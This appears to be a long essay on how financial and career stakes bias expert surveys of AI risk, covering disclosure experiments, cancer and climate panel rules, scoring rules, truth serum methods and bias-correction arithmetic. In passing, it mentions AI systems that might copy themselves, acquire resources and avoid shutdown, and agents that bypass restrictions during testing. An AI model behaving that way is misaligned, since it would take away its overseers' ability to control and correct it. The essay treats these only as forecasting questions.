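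Disclosure works better if advisers can avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers helped other people guess the number of filled dots in a grid. When all the advisers had a conflict, those who had to disclose it recommended a number that was 92 too high on average, compared with 29 for those who didn't. In the next experiment, advisers could choose to be paid for accuracy instead. The conflict was chosen by 63% of advisers who didn't have to disclose it and 33% of those who did. The average advice was 62 too high without disclosure and 8 too high with it.

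An Anthropic engineer won't sell shares in order to fill in a survey, so the first of these dot experiments is the better guide to equity. The second is more relevant to consulting, because a professor who knows in advance that an expert panel will publish its members' consulting income might turn down consulting work.

Unlike the advisers in both experiments, survey respondents don't earn money from a reader's mistake and can disclose their stakes anonymously. They probably feel less entitled to exaggerate, but nobody seems to have tested this on AI experts.

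A bigger problem is that readers may not know what to do with a disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020) argue that disclosure looks most effective in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. They consider it much less useful in medicine, where bias is often unintentional. The same is probably true of AI, where most insiders seem to believe what they say.

Publishing results separately for groups with different stakes may help, because readers can compare them. In one of the studies that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people gave less weight to conflicted advice when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. But they did so only if they received both at once, knew which advice was conflicted, and could see that it was biased. Readers of an AI survey would see the groups' answers together, but they wouldn't agree on which group was unbiased.

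### How cancer and climate panels handle conflicts

Official scientific bodies can go further than disclosure and exclude people with conflicts of interest. The WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) convenes working groups to decide whether chemicals and other agents cause cancer. Members write the evaluation and vote on it if they can't agree, and IARC requires them to be free of such conflicts.

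According to *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation* (Cogliano, Baan and colleagues, 2004), IARC can include experts who have a conflict of interest as "invited specialists", who join the discussions but can't chair a meeting, draft the text on cancer or take part in the evaluation. IARC also posts the names of likely members about two months before a meeting so that outsiders can report undeclared conflicts. IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) added that members should take no paid work on the subject, such as testifying as an expert witness, until the evaluation is published.

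The IPCC relies more on balance. It handles strongly held views by choosing authors who disagree with each other. It treats a conflict of interest differently, defining it as a case where someone could gain directly and materially from what a report concludes. Authors must usually resolve such a conflict, for instance by selling an investment or staying out of certain decisions. The IPCC can make an exception for someone whose contribution is unique, but must then disclose the conflict and its reasons publicly.

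This distinction matters for AI because critics often treat a belief in catastrophe as a conflict of interest. Under the IPCC's rules, a professor who is convinced that AI will kill everyone and gains nothing from saying so has no conflict. An employee who owns shares or a researcher who depends on grants may have one, whatever they believe.

In 2004, IARC asked experts only about ties to commercial entities. The same question on an AI panel would identify an employee of an AI company but not a researcher funded by a charity such as Coefficient Giving. The form that IARC (2022) uses covers any interest that people could reasonably think affects an expert's objectivity. An AI panel that wanted to treat both sides equally would need this broader wording.

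Declarations of interest are useful only if people give enough accurate information in them. An IPCC (2018) document records that in 2013 a committee reviewed the forms of all 45 members of the IPCC's two governing bureaus and found no conflict of interest. Some committee members had worried earlier that the forms contained too little information.

Excluding people with stakes can also remove much of a panel's expertise. The IAP, a network of science academies, rejected rigid rules partly because the most competent people in a field often hold positions that look like conflicts of interest. Industry staff make up 22% of LEAP's experts, and 28% of those who responded to its first survey had ties to effective altruism. If LEAP excluded both groups, it could lose up to half of its experts, including most of those who have worked with unreleased models. Many of the remaining professors would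 still have stakes.

Unlike a panel that has to agree on one text, a survey can report each group's answers separately, so it doesn't need to exclude anyone. For panels, IARC's approach would suit narrow questions that many outsiders are competent to judge, such as whether a model's instructions would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Company scientists could present their tests, and biologists without ties to AI companies or safety funders could vote. For a question as broad as whether humans will keep control of AI, there may be too few qualified people without a stake, so the IPCC's method of balancing people with different stakes would be more practical.

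Either kind of panel should vote in private. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which some advisers gained only if the other person chose the worse of two lotteries. When these advisers recommended the worse lottery, 52% of people chose it if they didn't know about the adviser's interest, and 81% did if the adviser had told them. People who had been told trusted the advice less, but felt uncomfortable rejecting it because that might look like an accusation. Fewer of them followed it when they could choose in private. An academic on an AI panel might feel the same discomfort about contradicting a colleague who has just disclosed $5 million in equity.

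### Paying people to be honest

A survey team can also make it expensive to misreport a forecast. The best-known proper scoring rule uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose that a survey pays

payment = $100 × (1 − Brier score)

and that an AI company employee believes there is a 20% chance of a cyberattack by AI agents causing over $10 billion in damage next year. The employee considers reporting 5% to make AI look safer.

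| Forecast reported | Payment if it happens | Payment if it doesn't | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (honest) | $36.00 | $96.00 | 0.2 × $36.00 + 0.8 × $96.00 = $84.00 |
| 5% (shaded) | $9.75 | $99.75 | 0.2 × $9.75 + 0.8 × $99.75 = $81.75 |

The employee expects to lose $2.25 by shading the forecast 15 points. In general, the expected loss is $100 × (belief − report)², so a dishonest answer in either direction has an expected cost. Because the difference is squared, small distortions cost very little. Shading the forecast by 5 points would cost 25 cents.

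An employee with $5 million in equity would gain more than the $2.25 lost by shading a forecast by 15 points if the dishonest answer raised the value of those shares by one part in two million. One answer among hundreds may not have even that much effect. But if the employee's manager could see the answer, a good relationship with the manager would be worth far more than $2.25. Anonymity removes that motive at no cost, so it probably encourages honesty more than the payment does. Larger payments soon become unaffordable. If they were 100 times larger, shading by 15 points would cost the employee $225, but the organizers would have to pay 300 honest respondents with the same belief a total of about $2.5 million for a single question.

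Scoring rules also fail to reward honest forecasts of extinction. Forecasters can spend the payment only if humanity survives, so they earn the most usable money by reporting a 0% chance of extinction.

Even a generous payment for accuracy would mainly encourage people to report their beliefs honestly, because an employee whose equity has already led them to believe 5% is right expects to earn the most by reporting 5%. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier research in which proper scoring rules improved forecast accuracy compared with no incentive, but the Berlin dot experiment detected no effect of accuracy payments on beliefs.

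### Questions that nobody can score in time

Some methods pay people according to how their answers compare with other people's, so they work even if nobody ever learns the truth. Dražen Prelec proposed the best-known one, *Bayesian truth serum*, in 2004. A survey could use it when asking whether AI companies will handle dangerous models responsibly.

1. Everyone answers yes or no.
2. Everyone also predicts what percentage of respondents will give each answer.
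3. The team compares how common each answer was with how common people had predicted it would be, on average. An answer earns points if it is more common than predicted and loses points if it is less common.
4. People also earn points for accurate predictions.

In the third step, an answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its average predicted share. The average is geometric, which means it multiplies the predictions instead of adding them. Suppose 40% of respondents say no. They predict that 40% will say no, while those who say yes predict 25%. The average prediction is then about 30%, and "no" scores ln(40/30) ≈ +0.29.

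When people answer, they don't know that "no" will score better, and they tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone whose honest answer is yes expects only 25% of people to say no, but knows that those people will predict a higher figure, so the average prediction should be about 28%. This person therefore expects "no" to be less common than predicted and to lose points. Each side expects to do best by telling the truth, provided that there are many respondents, they reason in roughly this way, and nothing outside the survey gives them a stronger reason to lie.

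*Reciprocal scoring*, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, is simpler and works with probabilities:

1. The team divides skilled forecasters at random into two groups that can't communicate.
2. Each forecaster in the first group predicts the median forecast of the second group, and the other way round.
3. The closer the prediction, the more the forecaster earns.

If forecasters expect the other group to be careful and well informed, they can best predict its median by estimating the truth themselves, so they have a reason to do that carefully. The XPT used this method for its long-run questions, including extinction.

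Paying two groups of forecasters to predict each other's estimates doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares, and neither does Bayesian truth serum. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 25%, but all the forecasters own equity and have come to believe it is 5%. Both groups will say 5%, predict each other perfectly and earn the full payment. Bayesian truth serum would also pay people for honestly reporting an opinion they hold because of their equity.

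Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who has overcome the bias can earn less by answering honestly. Someone who privately thinks 25% but knows that colleagues say 5% will earn more by saying 5%. Putting employees in one group and safety researchers in the other wouldn't solve this, because each side would earn money by predicting what its opponents say. It is better to have the same mixture of stakes in both groups, and to ask people separately what they themselves believe.

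### When a vote share becomes a probability

Answers about other people's opinions are easy to misread, as happened with LEAP's first survey. Panelists read slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match for the world in December 2030. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The first version of the paper reported this as "a 23% chance" that the world would most closely match that scenario.

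Two panelists can predict the same share of votes for "rapid" and still disagree about how likely it is to be the most popular choice. Suppose both answer 23%. One is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 49% "moderate", so this panelist gives "rapid" almost no chance of coming first. The other thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will, so this panelist gives it a 23% chance of coming first.

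The Forecasting Research Institute quickly corrected the wording after readers pointed out the mistake. The team had no obvious reason to want this error, but a group with a stake in fast or slow progress could have quoted whichever version sounded better.

Stakes can also affect how this question resolves, because the panel's opinion in 2030 will decide it. By then, some panelists may have joined AI companies, and others may have spent five years publicly defending a slow forecast. If these stakes bias their view of what has happened, LEAP will treat the biased view as the correct answer.

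### Opponents who agree on a test

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree design a study together and agree in advance on what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with AI risk in 2023, bringing together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half skeptical (Rosenberg, Karger et al., *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The worried participants were experts on the subject, and most of the skeptics were superforecasters.

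After about two months of discussion, the worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much toward the other. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' estimates implied that learning the answer would narrow the roughly 20-point gap between the groups by only about 1 percentage point.

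The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction or other severe harm, such as a collapse in population or very low well-being. Many of the skeptics expected large changes to take longer.

The two groups had read and discussed the same arguments for weeks, so a lack of information probably doesn't explain most of the gap. As in the XPT, the experts' careers and different starting beliefs about how fast the world can change could each explain some of it.

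Agreeing on a test in advance is still useful, because it makes later excuses easier to spot. Suppose a skeptic puts the risk at 1% today, and says it would be 5% if evaluators found the dangerous abilities by 2030 and 0.5% if they didn't. Today's estimate should be the average of the other two, weighted by how likely each result is. If *q* is the chance that evaluators find the abilities, then

5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 1, so *q* ≈ 0.11

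The skeptic should therefore think there is an 11% chance that evaluators will find the abilities. If the skeptic says 40% when asked directly, the estimates contradict each other. If evaluators find the abilities and the skeptic stays at 1%, the skeptic needs a new reason that would have been just as convincing before the result. An employee with equity or a researcher on a grant could make the same commitment, and a survey could collect hundreds of these commitments.

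### A protocol for survey teams

1. Before inviting anyone, publish the list or definition of the population, the questions, and the comparisons that the team will make.
2. Ask one critic who is worried about AI and one who is not to review the questions, and record what each expects the survey to find.
3. Choose people at random within each stake group, with at least 100 respondents in each. Describe the subject neutrally in the invitation, as AI Impacts did for ESPAI.
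4. Promise anonymity, and keep individual answers from employers and funders.
5. Ask about equity, grants, consulting and job exposure in bands, before the risk questions for half of the respondents and after them for the rest.
6. Use a proper scoring rule for questions that will be settled within about three years. For later ones, pay a flat fee and try reciprocal scoring on a random half of the sample.
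7. Ask for people's own probabilities separately from their predictions of other people's answers, and report each in the words of the question.
8. Ask which events by 2030 would change each respondent's estimate, and by how much.
9. Offer a random sample of non-respondents a larger payment to answer three of the questions.
10. Publish the results for each band, with and without weights, along with the survey team's own answers to the questions about stakes.

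## How should answers already given be adjusted for the interests behind them?

Most people first see a survey after it has closed, when they can no longer change who took part or the wording of the questions. They can still adjust the answers, for instance by raising company employees' risk estimates or lowering those of safety researchers. But nothing in the answers shows how large the adjustment should be, or in which direction.

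### Two answers and three unknowns

A simple model separates what a group reports from what is true:

reported log-odds = true log-odds + group bias + noise

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3 and 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Adding a bias to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a positive number, so no correction can push a probability below 0% or above 100%.

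In this formula, the true value is the probability that a well-informed person without a stake would give. Group bias is anything that moves a whole group's average away from that value, which can include selection and one-sided information as well as the effect of a stake. Noise is individual error, which mostly cancels out in a large group.

Take again the invented survey in which safety researchers say 25% and employees with equity say 5%, and assume that both groups are large enough to ignore the noise. All the probabilities and bias factors in the AI examples below are invented too. The survey supplies two reported values, but the model has three unknowns: the truth and one bias for each group. Any true value fits the answers perfectly if the biases are right:

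| If the true risk is | Researchers' odds are | Employees' odds are |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 times too high | 5.2 times too high |
| 5% | 6.3 times too high | Correct |
| 25% | Correct | 6.3 times too low |
| 60% | 4.5 times too low | 28.5 times too low |

The answers show only that the researchers' odds are 6.3 times the employees'. Surveying ten times as many people would reduce the noise but leave the table unchanged. Adding a third group, such as superforecasters, would provide another answer with its own unknown bias. Correcting the answers, or choosing not to, therefore requires an assumption from outside the survey.

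### Four ways to correct the same survey

A natural first step is to average the two groups' log-odds. They are about −1.10 and −2.94, so the average is −2.02, or a probability of 11.7%. Now suppose a reader suspects that stakes have doubled the researchers' odds, halved the employees' odds, or both:

| Assumption | Researchers, corrected | Employees, corrected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group is biased | 25% | 5% | 11.7% |
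| Both are biased | 14.3% | 9.5% | 11.7% |
| Only the researchers are biased | 14.3% | 5% | 8.6% |
| Only the employees are biased | 25% | 9.5% | 15.8% |

Halving one group's odds and doubling the other's leaves the average at 11.7%. That figure is right only if the biases are zero or happen to cancel, though reporting it may feel neutral. If only one group is biased, the average is off by 3 or 4 percentage points.

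The choice of averaging method and group weights matters about as much. The ordinary average of 25% and 5% is 15%, not 11.7%. If the team pools everyone's log-odds without giving the groups equal weight, 300 employees and 100 researchers give 7.7%, while 100 employees and 300 researchers give 17.4%. A headline figure for "experts" can therefore depend on how many people from each group responded.

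The best course is to publish the range with its assumption. If one of the groups has doubled or halved its odds, the risk is between 8.6% and 15.8%. A reader who isn't sure which way the stakes bias the answers needs a wider range, which runs from 6.2% to 20.9% if both groups' odds could be off by a factor of two in the same direction.

Many decisions come out the same across the whole range of estimates. If a safety test is worth its cost whenever the risk exceeds 3%, and the whole range is above 3%, nobody needs to settle who is biased. If the threshold is 12%, and that falls inside the range, the reader needs better evidence about the biases, because averaging the estimates differently won't help.

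In some fields, the estimates of interested parties can be compared with those of technical experts. *Environmental Regulation Informed by Biased Stakeholders* (Ambec and Coria, 2026) describes one such comparison, made by the European Chemicals Agency in 2017. Firms that wanted to keep using hazardous chemicals put the total benefits at 100 times the costs, while technical experts put them at 15 times. Someone who trusts the experts can divide the firms' ratio by about seven. Ambec and Coria find it hard to say whether the firms exaggerated on purpose or lacked the skill to assess the risks, but the correction is the same in both cases. AI risk has no equivalent of those experts, because the two sides don't agree on whom to treat as unbiased.

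The right adjustment may also be zero. *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?* (DellaVigna and Hermle, 2014) examined film reviews in outlets owned by News Corp. and Time Warner, which also owned film studios. After accounting for tastes the outlets and studios shared, it found no evidence that the outlets favored their own group's films. Readers who discounted the reviews of those films because of who owned the outlet would have judged the films less accurately.

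### When a warning costs the speaker something

The same reasoning applies to a single person's statement. What matters is how much more likely the person would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if danger is high / chance of the statement if danger is low)

The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% probability that the danger from AI is high, and hears a warning from one of two people:

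| Speaker | Chance of warning if danger is high | If danger is low | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from warning | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 13% |
| Loses from warning | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 40% |

After the second speaker's warning, the old odds of 1 to 9 become 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. This speaker would usually keep quiet even if the danger were high. The warning is still useful evidence because the speaker would almost never give it if the danger were low.

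Silence is also evidence, but the first speaker's silence should change our estimate more than the second's, whereas the opposite is true of their warnings. If the first speaker, who usually warns, gives no warning, the probability falls from 10% to about 5%. If the second gives none, it falls only to about 8%. By the same logic, when a safety researcher who depends on worried donors announces that a danger has turned out to be small, the announcement deserves more attention than the same one from a company.

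Ambec and Coria model an extreme version of this idea, in which a regulator asks a firm and an environmental organization whether to ban a product. The firm cares less about harm than the regulator does, so it recommends a ban only if the harm is so large that a ban is clearly right. A single firm's support is therefore enough to justify a ban, and a single environmental organization's support is enough to justify keeping the product on the market.

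They compared this prediction with 4,939 comments on chemicals that the European Union (EU) considered regulating. About 3% of firms' comments supported regulation, compared with 90% of environmental groups' comments. On average, firms' support was 11% for chemicals that the EU went on to regulate and 4% for the others. Environmental groups' support differed little, at 94% and 92%.

The firms' pattern resembles the second speaker's, but the correlations are with regulators' decisions, not with how dangerous the chemicals were. The most hazardous chemicals may have led both firms and regulators to favor control. The data also don't support the stronger claim that one firm's dissent settles the matter. At least one firm supported regulation for 40% of the regulated chemicals and for 52% of the unregulated ones. Some of those firms may have had private reasons, since a company that sells a substitute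 gains from a ban.

Warnings from AI companies raise the same doubt about whether the speaker gains or loses by speaking. Jacob Coxon gave up equity to speak, which puts him closer to the second speaker, but a chief executive's warning might frighten customers or impress investors. If a reader thinks the two cases equally likely, the probability of a warning is 0.55 if danger is high and 0.325 if it is low. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.7, which raises the probability of high danger from 10% to about 16%. That is much closer to 13% than to 40%, because a speaker who gains from warning would often do so even if danger were low.

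How the reader heard of the warning also matters. The figures of 0.3 and 0.05 apply to an employee whom the reader picked in advance. In a company of 5,000 such people, about 250 would warn even if the danger were low, so hearing that one has warned is almost no evidence. The share of employees who warn would be much more informative.

A reader can multiply the ratios for several colleagues only if their warnings are independent. Two such warnings, each with a ratio of 6, would raise a probability of 10% to 80%. But if both employees relied on the same internal test, the second warning adds little to the first.

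### How much do readers discount conflicted research?

Readers already make corrections of this kind informally. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, measured them with a survey of economists and 1,500 American adults. Participants read short descriptions of research findings and rated how far they believed each one. They then learned of a possible conflict of interest and stated how it changed their trust. On average, trust fell by 28%, but the details made a large difference:

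| What participants learned | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| The author received $10,000 in consulting fees from an interested company | −37% |
| The author received $1 million in such fees | −44% |
| A company supplied private data, and the result favored its industry | −27% |
| A company supplied private data, and the result went against its industry | −13% |
| The company that supplied the data could review the paper before release | −52% |
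| The company had waived that right | +12% |

Participants reacted strongly to the presence of a fee but only slightly to its size. A fee 100 times larger lowered trust in the author by another 7 points. If people read AI surveys the same way, they may discount the answers of an engineer with $20,000 in shares almost as heavily as those of one with $20 million.

Trust fell half as far when the finding was unwelcome to the industry, so people gave some credit to results against the industry's interest. Control over publication mattered most, which is relevant to outside evaluators of AI models because their agreements with companies often allow redactions or delays. However, a right to remove confidential details is narrower than a right to block a paper.

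Economists were more forgiving of conflicts in their own specialty. When an author had earned $400,000 as a merger expert for a private company, trust fell by 23% among economists who study industries and by 39% among financial economists. For a study of a trading strategy whose author had received $1 million in consulting fees, trust fell by 36% among the industry economists and by 15% among the financial economists. Barrios and colleagues checked whether specialists had already expected more conflicts in their own field. If so, they should have trusted its findings less before the disclosure, but they didn't. A safety researcher who heavily discounts the views of company employees but only lightly discounts those of fellow grantees could be making the same mistake, as could an employee who does the reverse.

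The headline figure in the study is larger than 28%. Barrios and colleagues argue that participants had already marked each finding down a little, in case it had a conflict, before they learned that it did. The full discount, compared with research known to be free of conflicts, is

discount = *r* / (1 − *λ*(1 − *r*))

where *r* is the loss of trust and *λ* is the share of studies that participants expected to have conflicts. Barrios and colleagues didn't ask participants for *λ*. They used the share of articles in a leading economics journal that had a potential conflict, which was 39%. With *r* at 28%, this gives 0.28 / (1 − 0.39 × 0.72) ≈ 39%.

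An article in ProMarket accepts the logic of the discount but questions this assumption about how common conflicts are. The assumption matters because the discount would be 28% if participants had expected no conflicts and 56% if they had expected them in 70% of studies. The percentages also depend on the researchers' judgment, since participants chose phrases and the researchers converted them into numbers, deciding, for example, that a "serious" loss of trust meant 50%. The comparisons between types of conflict are therefore more reliable than the overall size of the discount.

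People may discount conflicted research less in practice than in a survey about conflicts. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?*, a study of medical journals, found that when a change in journal policy led authors to disclose a conflict, their earlier articles received fewer citations. Articles with disclosures were also 7% to 16.5% less likely to reach a list of recommended reading for family doctors, according to Barrios and colleagues. In the two economics journals they examined, papers with and without conflicts received similar numbers of citations.

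None of this shows how large the discount should be. Barrios and colleagues tried to estimate it from research on quantitative easing, where all the studies with central bank authors found a significant effect on output, compared with half of the others. They calculated that a rational reader who learned of a central bank tie should trust a study 16% less. The closest case in the survey was an author who had been an expert witness for the government. Trust fell by 8%, or by 21% when participants also learned of a payment. Those drops look roughly right, but the calculation depends on treating researchers outside central banks as unbiased. A similar calculation for AI would require assuming that either the employees or the safety researchers are unbiased, which is the point in dispute.

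A review of 53 medical articles suggests that findings from interested parties should be discounted more when the method leaves researchers more choices. If half of independent studies favored a drug, the pooled results imply that 56% of company-funded randomized trials would, compared with 96% of company-funded observational studies. Researchers usually fix the design of a randomized trial in advance, so they have fewer choices to make once they see the data. An estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe has no fixed design, which is a reason to allow for a larger bias than in a drug trial, but not to assume which direction it runs.

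### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

A team can measure how well someone answers questions that have been settled, instead of guessing a bias from that person's job. The mathematician Roger Cooke built the *classical model* on this idea. As *Expert Elicitation* explains, experts answer the questions of interest along with calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the team knows or will soon learn. The team scores the experts on the calibration questions and gives better performers more weight on the other questions.

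For each quantity, experts usually give a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Hanea and Nane's *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* describes the two scores that determine an expert's weight. The calibration score measures how well the stated ranges match reality, and the information score rewards narrow ranges, so experts can't do well by always giving very wide ones. The weight depends on the product of the two scores.

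Suppose two experts each answer ten calibration questions with 90% ranges. The first expert's ranges contain the true value nine times and the second's four times. Someone whose 90% ranges were honest and accurate would do as badly as the second expert only about once in 6,800 attempts, so the second gets almost no weight, however famous or well paid. The full method also checks whether the true values fall too often above or below the middle estimates.

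The method has a long record outside AI. Cooke and Goossens reviewed 45 expert panels from its first 17 years, nearly all of which used calibration questions. In later studies, weighting experts by their performance on calibration questions almost always beat weighting them equally when tested on those same questions, but it lost some of its advantage on new ones. Hanea and Nane warn that the method is fairly demanding because someone has to write good calibration questions for every panel.

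This method treats everyone alike, because employees and grantees earn weight in the same way and nobody has to argue about motives. It could also supply the outside information that the bias model needs. A team could ask about recent AI incidents whose details are not yet public, such as how many of a company's agents bypassed a restriction during testing last month. If employees' estimates were typically half the true number and safety researchers' were double, the team would have measured each group's bias instead of assuming it.

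Using those figures to correct an estimate of extinction would still mean assuming that people err about extinction in the same way as they do about questions that can be checked. The forecasting records give little support for this assumption, since accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risks. An economic stake could also distort only the answers that nobody can check, and not answers about last month, which experts know someone will check.

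Rare events cause a further problem. Suppose one expert gives each of a series of unlikely disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If none of the first ten disasters happens, the evidence favors the second expert by a factor of only 1.1. Reaching a factor of ten would take about 250 independent questions without a disaster. There are far fewer comparable AI catastrophes to ask about, and the ones that matter most would be unlike any of the others.

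Cooke's method is therefore best suited to the earlier steps toward a catastrophe, such as how often safeguards fail or how quickly companies detect a break-in. For the probability of the catastrophe itself, a team can report both performance-weighted and equally weighted results. If the two differ, readers learn that the answer depends on which experts they trust, though they still can't tell which result is right.

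### What a motive can and can't refute

A more basic objection is that readers should ignore interests and judge the argument, since inferring that a claim is false from the speaker's motive is a fallacy. OpenAI had much to gain from being believed about the Navier–Stokes problem, but nobody had to take its word, because anyone could run the proof through a checker.

Someone told only that "the risk is 25%" has to rely on the speaker's judgment, so the speaker's interests matter in the same way as their expertise. Most statements about AI risk fall between a proof and a bare number, and a reader should discount only the part that rests on trust. Someone who has checked an employee's argument and found it sound shouldn't then discount it because the employee owns shares, since that would count the same suspicion twice.

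A speaker's motive still matters when judging what they leave out. A company's safety report may contain only true facts and still omit the worst test result. A reader who notices the company's stake has reason to ask for the missing results, which is more useful than discounting what the report says.

Another objection is that an employee's equity can be used to explain away either a reassurance or a warning. A reader who would learn nothing from either statement must assume a likelihood ratio of one, meaning that employees are equally likely to warn whether the danger is high or low. That is possible, but it is a strong claim about people who work with the technology every day, and it needs its own evidence. Writing down the probability of a warning in each case before hearing the statement makes it harder to adjust the explanation afterwards.

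Accusing others of bias can also be profitable. *Merchants of Doubt* models how a firm can profit by casting doubt on an organization that brings scientific evidence to policymakers. For example, the firm can suggest that the organization may be run by radicals who would demand action whatever the evidence showed. This lowers the likelihood ratio of the organization's warnings. If acting is expensive, the policymaker may then do nothing, without the firm having to dispute the science.

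Readers should treat the accusation "they only say that for the money" as a claim by someone who may also have a stake. An AI investor who dismisses safety researchers as beholden to their donors would probably do so even if it were false, and a safety advocate who dismisses an AI company's engineers might too. The accusation deserves more weight if it comes with evidence that the money had an effect, such as a result that a funder suppressed.

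### Can opposed interests bring out the truth?

Readers might not need to correct for interests if the interested parties exposed each other's omissions. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies when this happens. In their analysis, the parties can hide evidence but can't fake it, because the decision maker can verify whatever they present.

If an AI company runs ten safety tests on a model and publishes only some of the results, a reader who knows there were ten tests and that the company wants to look safe can assume that any missing result is a failure. If the model passed six, the company then has every reason to publish all six passes, and the reader can infer the four failures. A reader this well informed and skeptical may not need competition between sources to learn the results.

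A reader who doesn't know how many tests there were might see six passes and conclude that the model is perfectly safe. Now suppose a safety group has the same ten results, wants the model to look dangerous, and publishes the four failures. Every result helps one side or the other, so all ten are published, and the reader needs neither background knowledge nor skepticism. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition can replace a reader's knowledge and skepticism if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In general, though, competition alone doesn't protect a reader who lacks them.

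Debates about AI often fail to meet these conditions. Much of the evidence is inside the companies, and safety groups can't publish failures they have never seen. The two sides also share some interests. A company seeking investors and a safety group seeking donations would both dislike evidence that AI progress was about to stall, so neither would be eager to publish it. Workers whose jobs AI threatens might have more reason to publish it, but they rarely have the data.

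Adding a source with opposite interests can even leave the reader less well informed. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, studied parties that hold different pieces of evidence and lose something either by publishing it or by hiding it. If they lose by publishing, perhaps because it reveals trade secrets, a company with mildly reassuring evidence may withhold it and expect other people's evidence to reassure the reader anyway. Each party then publishes less because the other exists, and the reader can learn less from the two than from one alone.

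If hiding evidence is what costs money, the effect reverses. Each party expects the other's evidence to reduce what it gains by staying silent, so both publish more and the reader always benefits. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which American regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of claims of deaths and injuries. On this analysis, similar fines for AI companies that conceal dangerous test results would also make outside critics more useful.

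The parties in these models can't lie, but people who forecast AI catastrophe can misstate what they believe. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) models two opposed sources that can misreport the facts, with a penalty that rises with the size of the lie. The second source restrains the first but also adds its own distortions. It reliably helps the reader only if its penalty for lying is high enough. A sufficiently skeptical reader can sometimes learn almost everything from a single biased source and do better than with two.

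Experts with opposing interests should help most with claims that can be checked soon. A company that misdescribes last month's break-in risks being exposed by its critics, and it can expose a critic who invents one. Neither side risks much by estimating the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. An employee who says 5% and a safety researcher who says 25% could debate for years without revealing which of them is biased.
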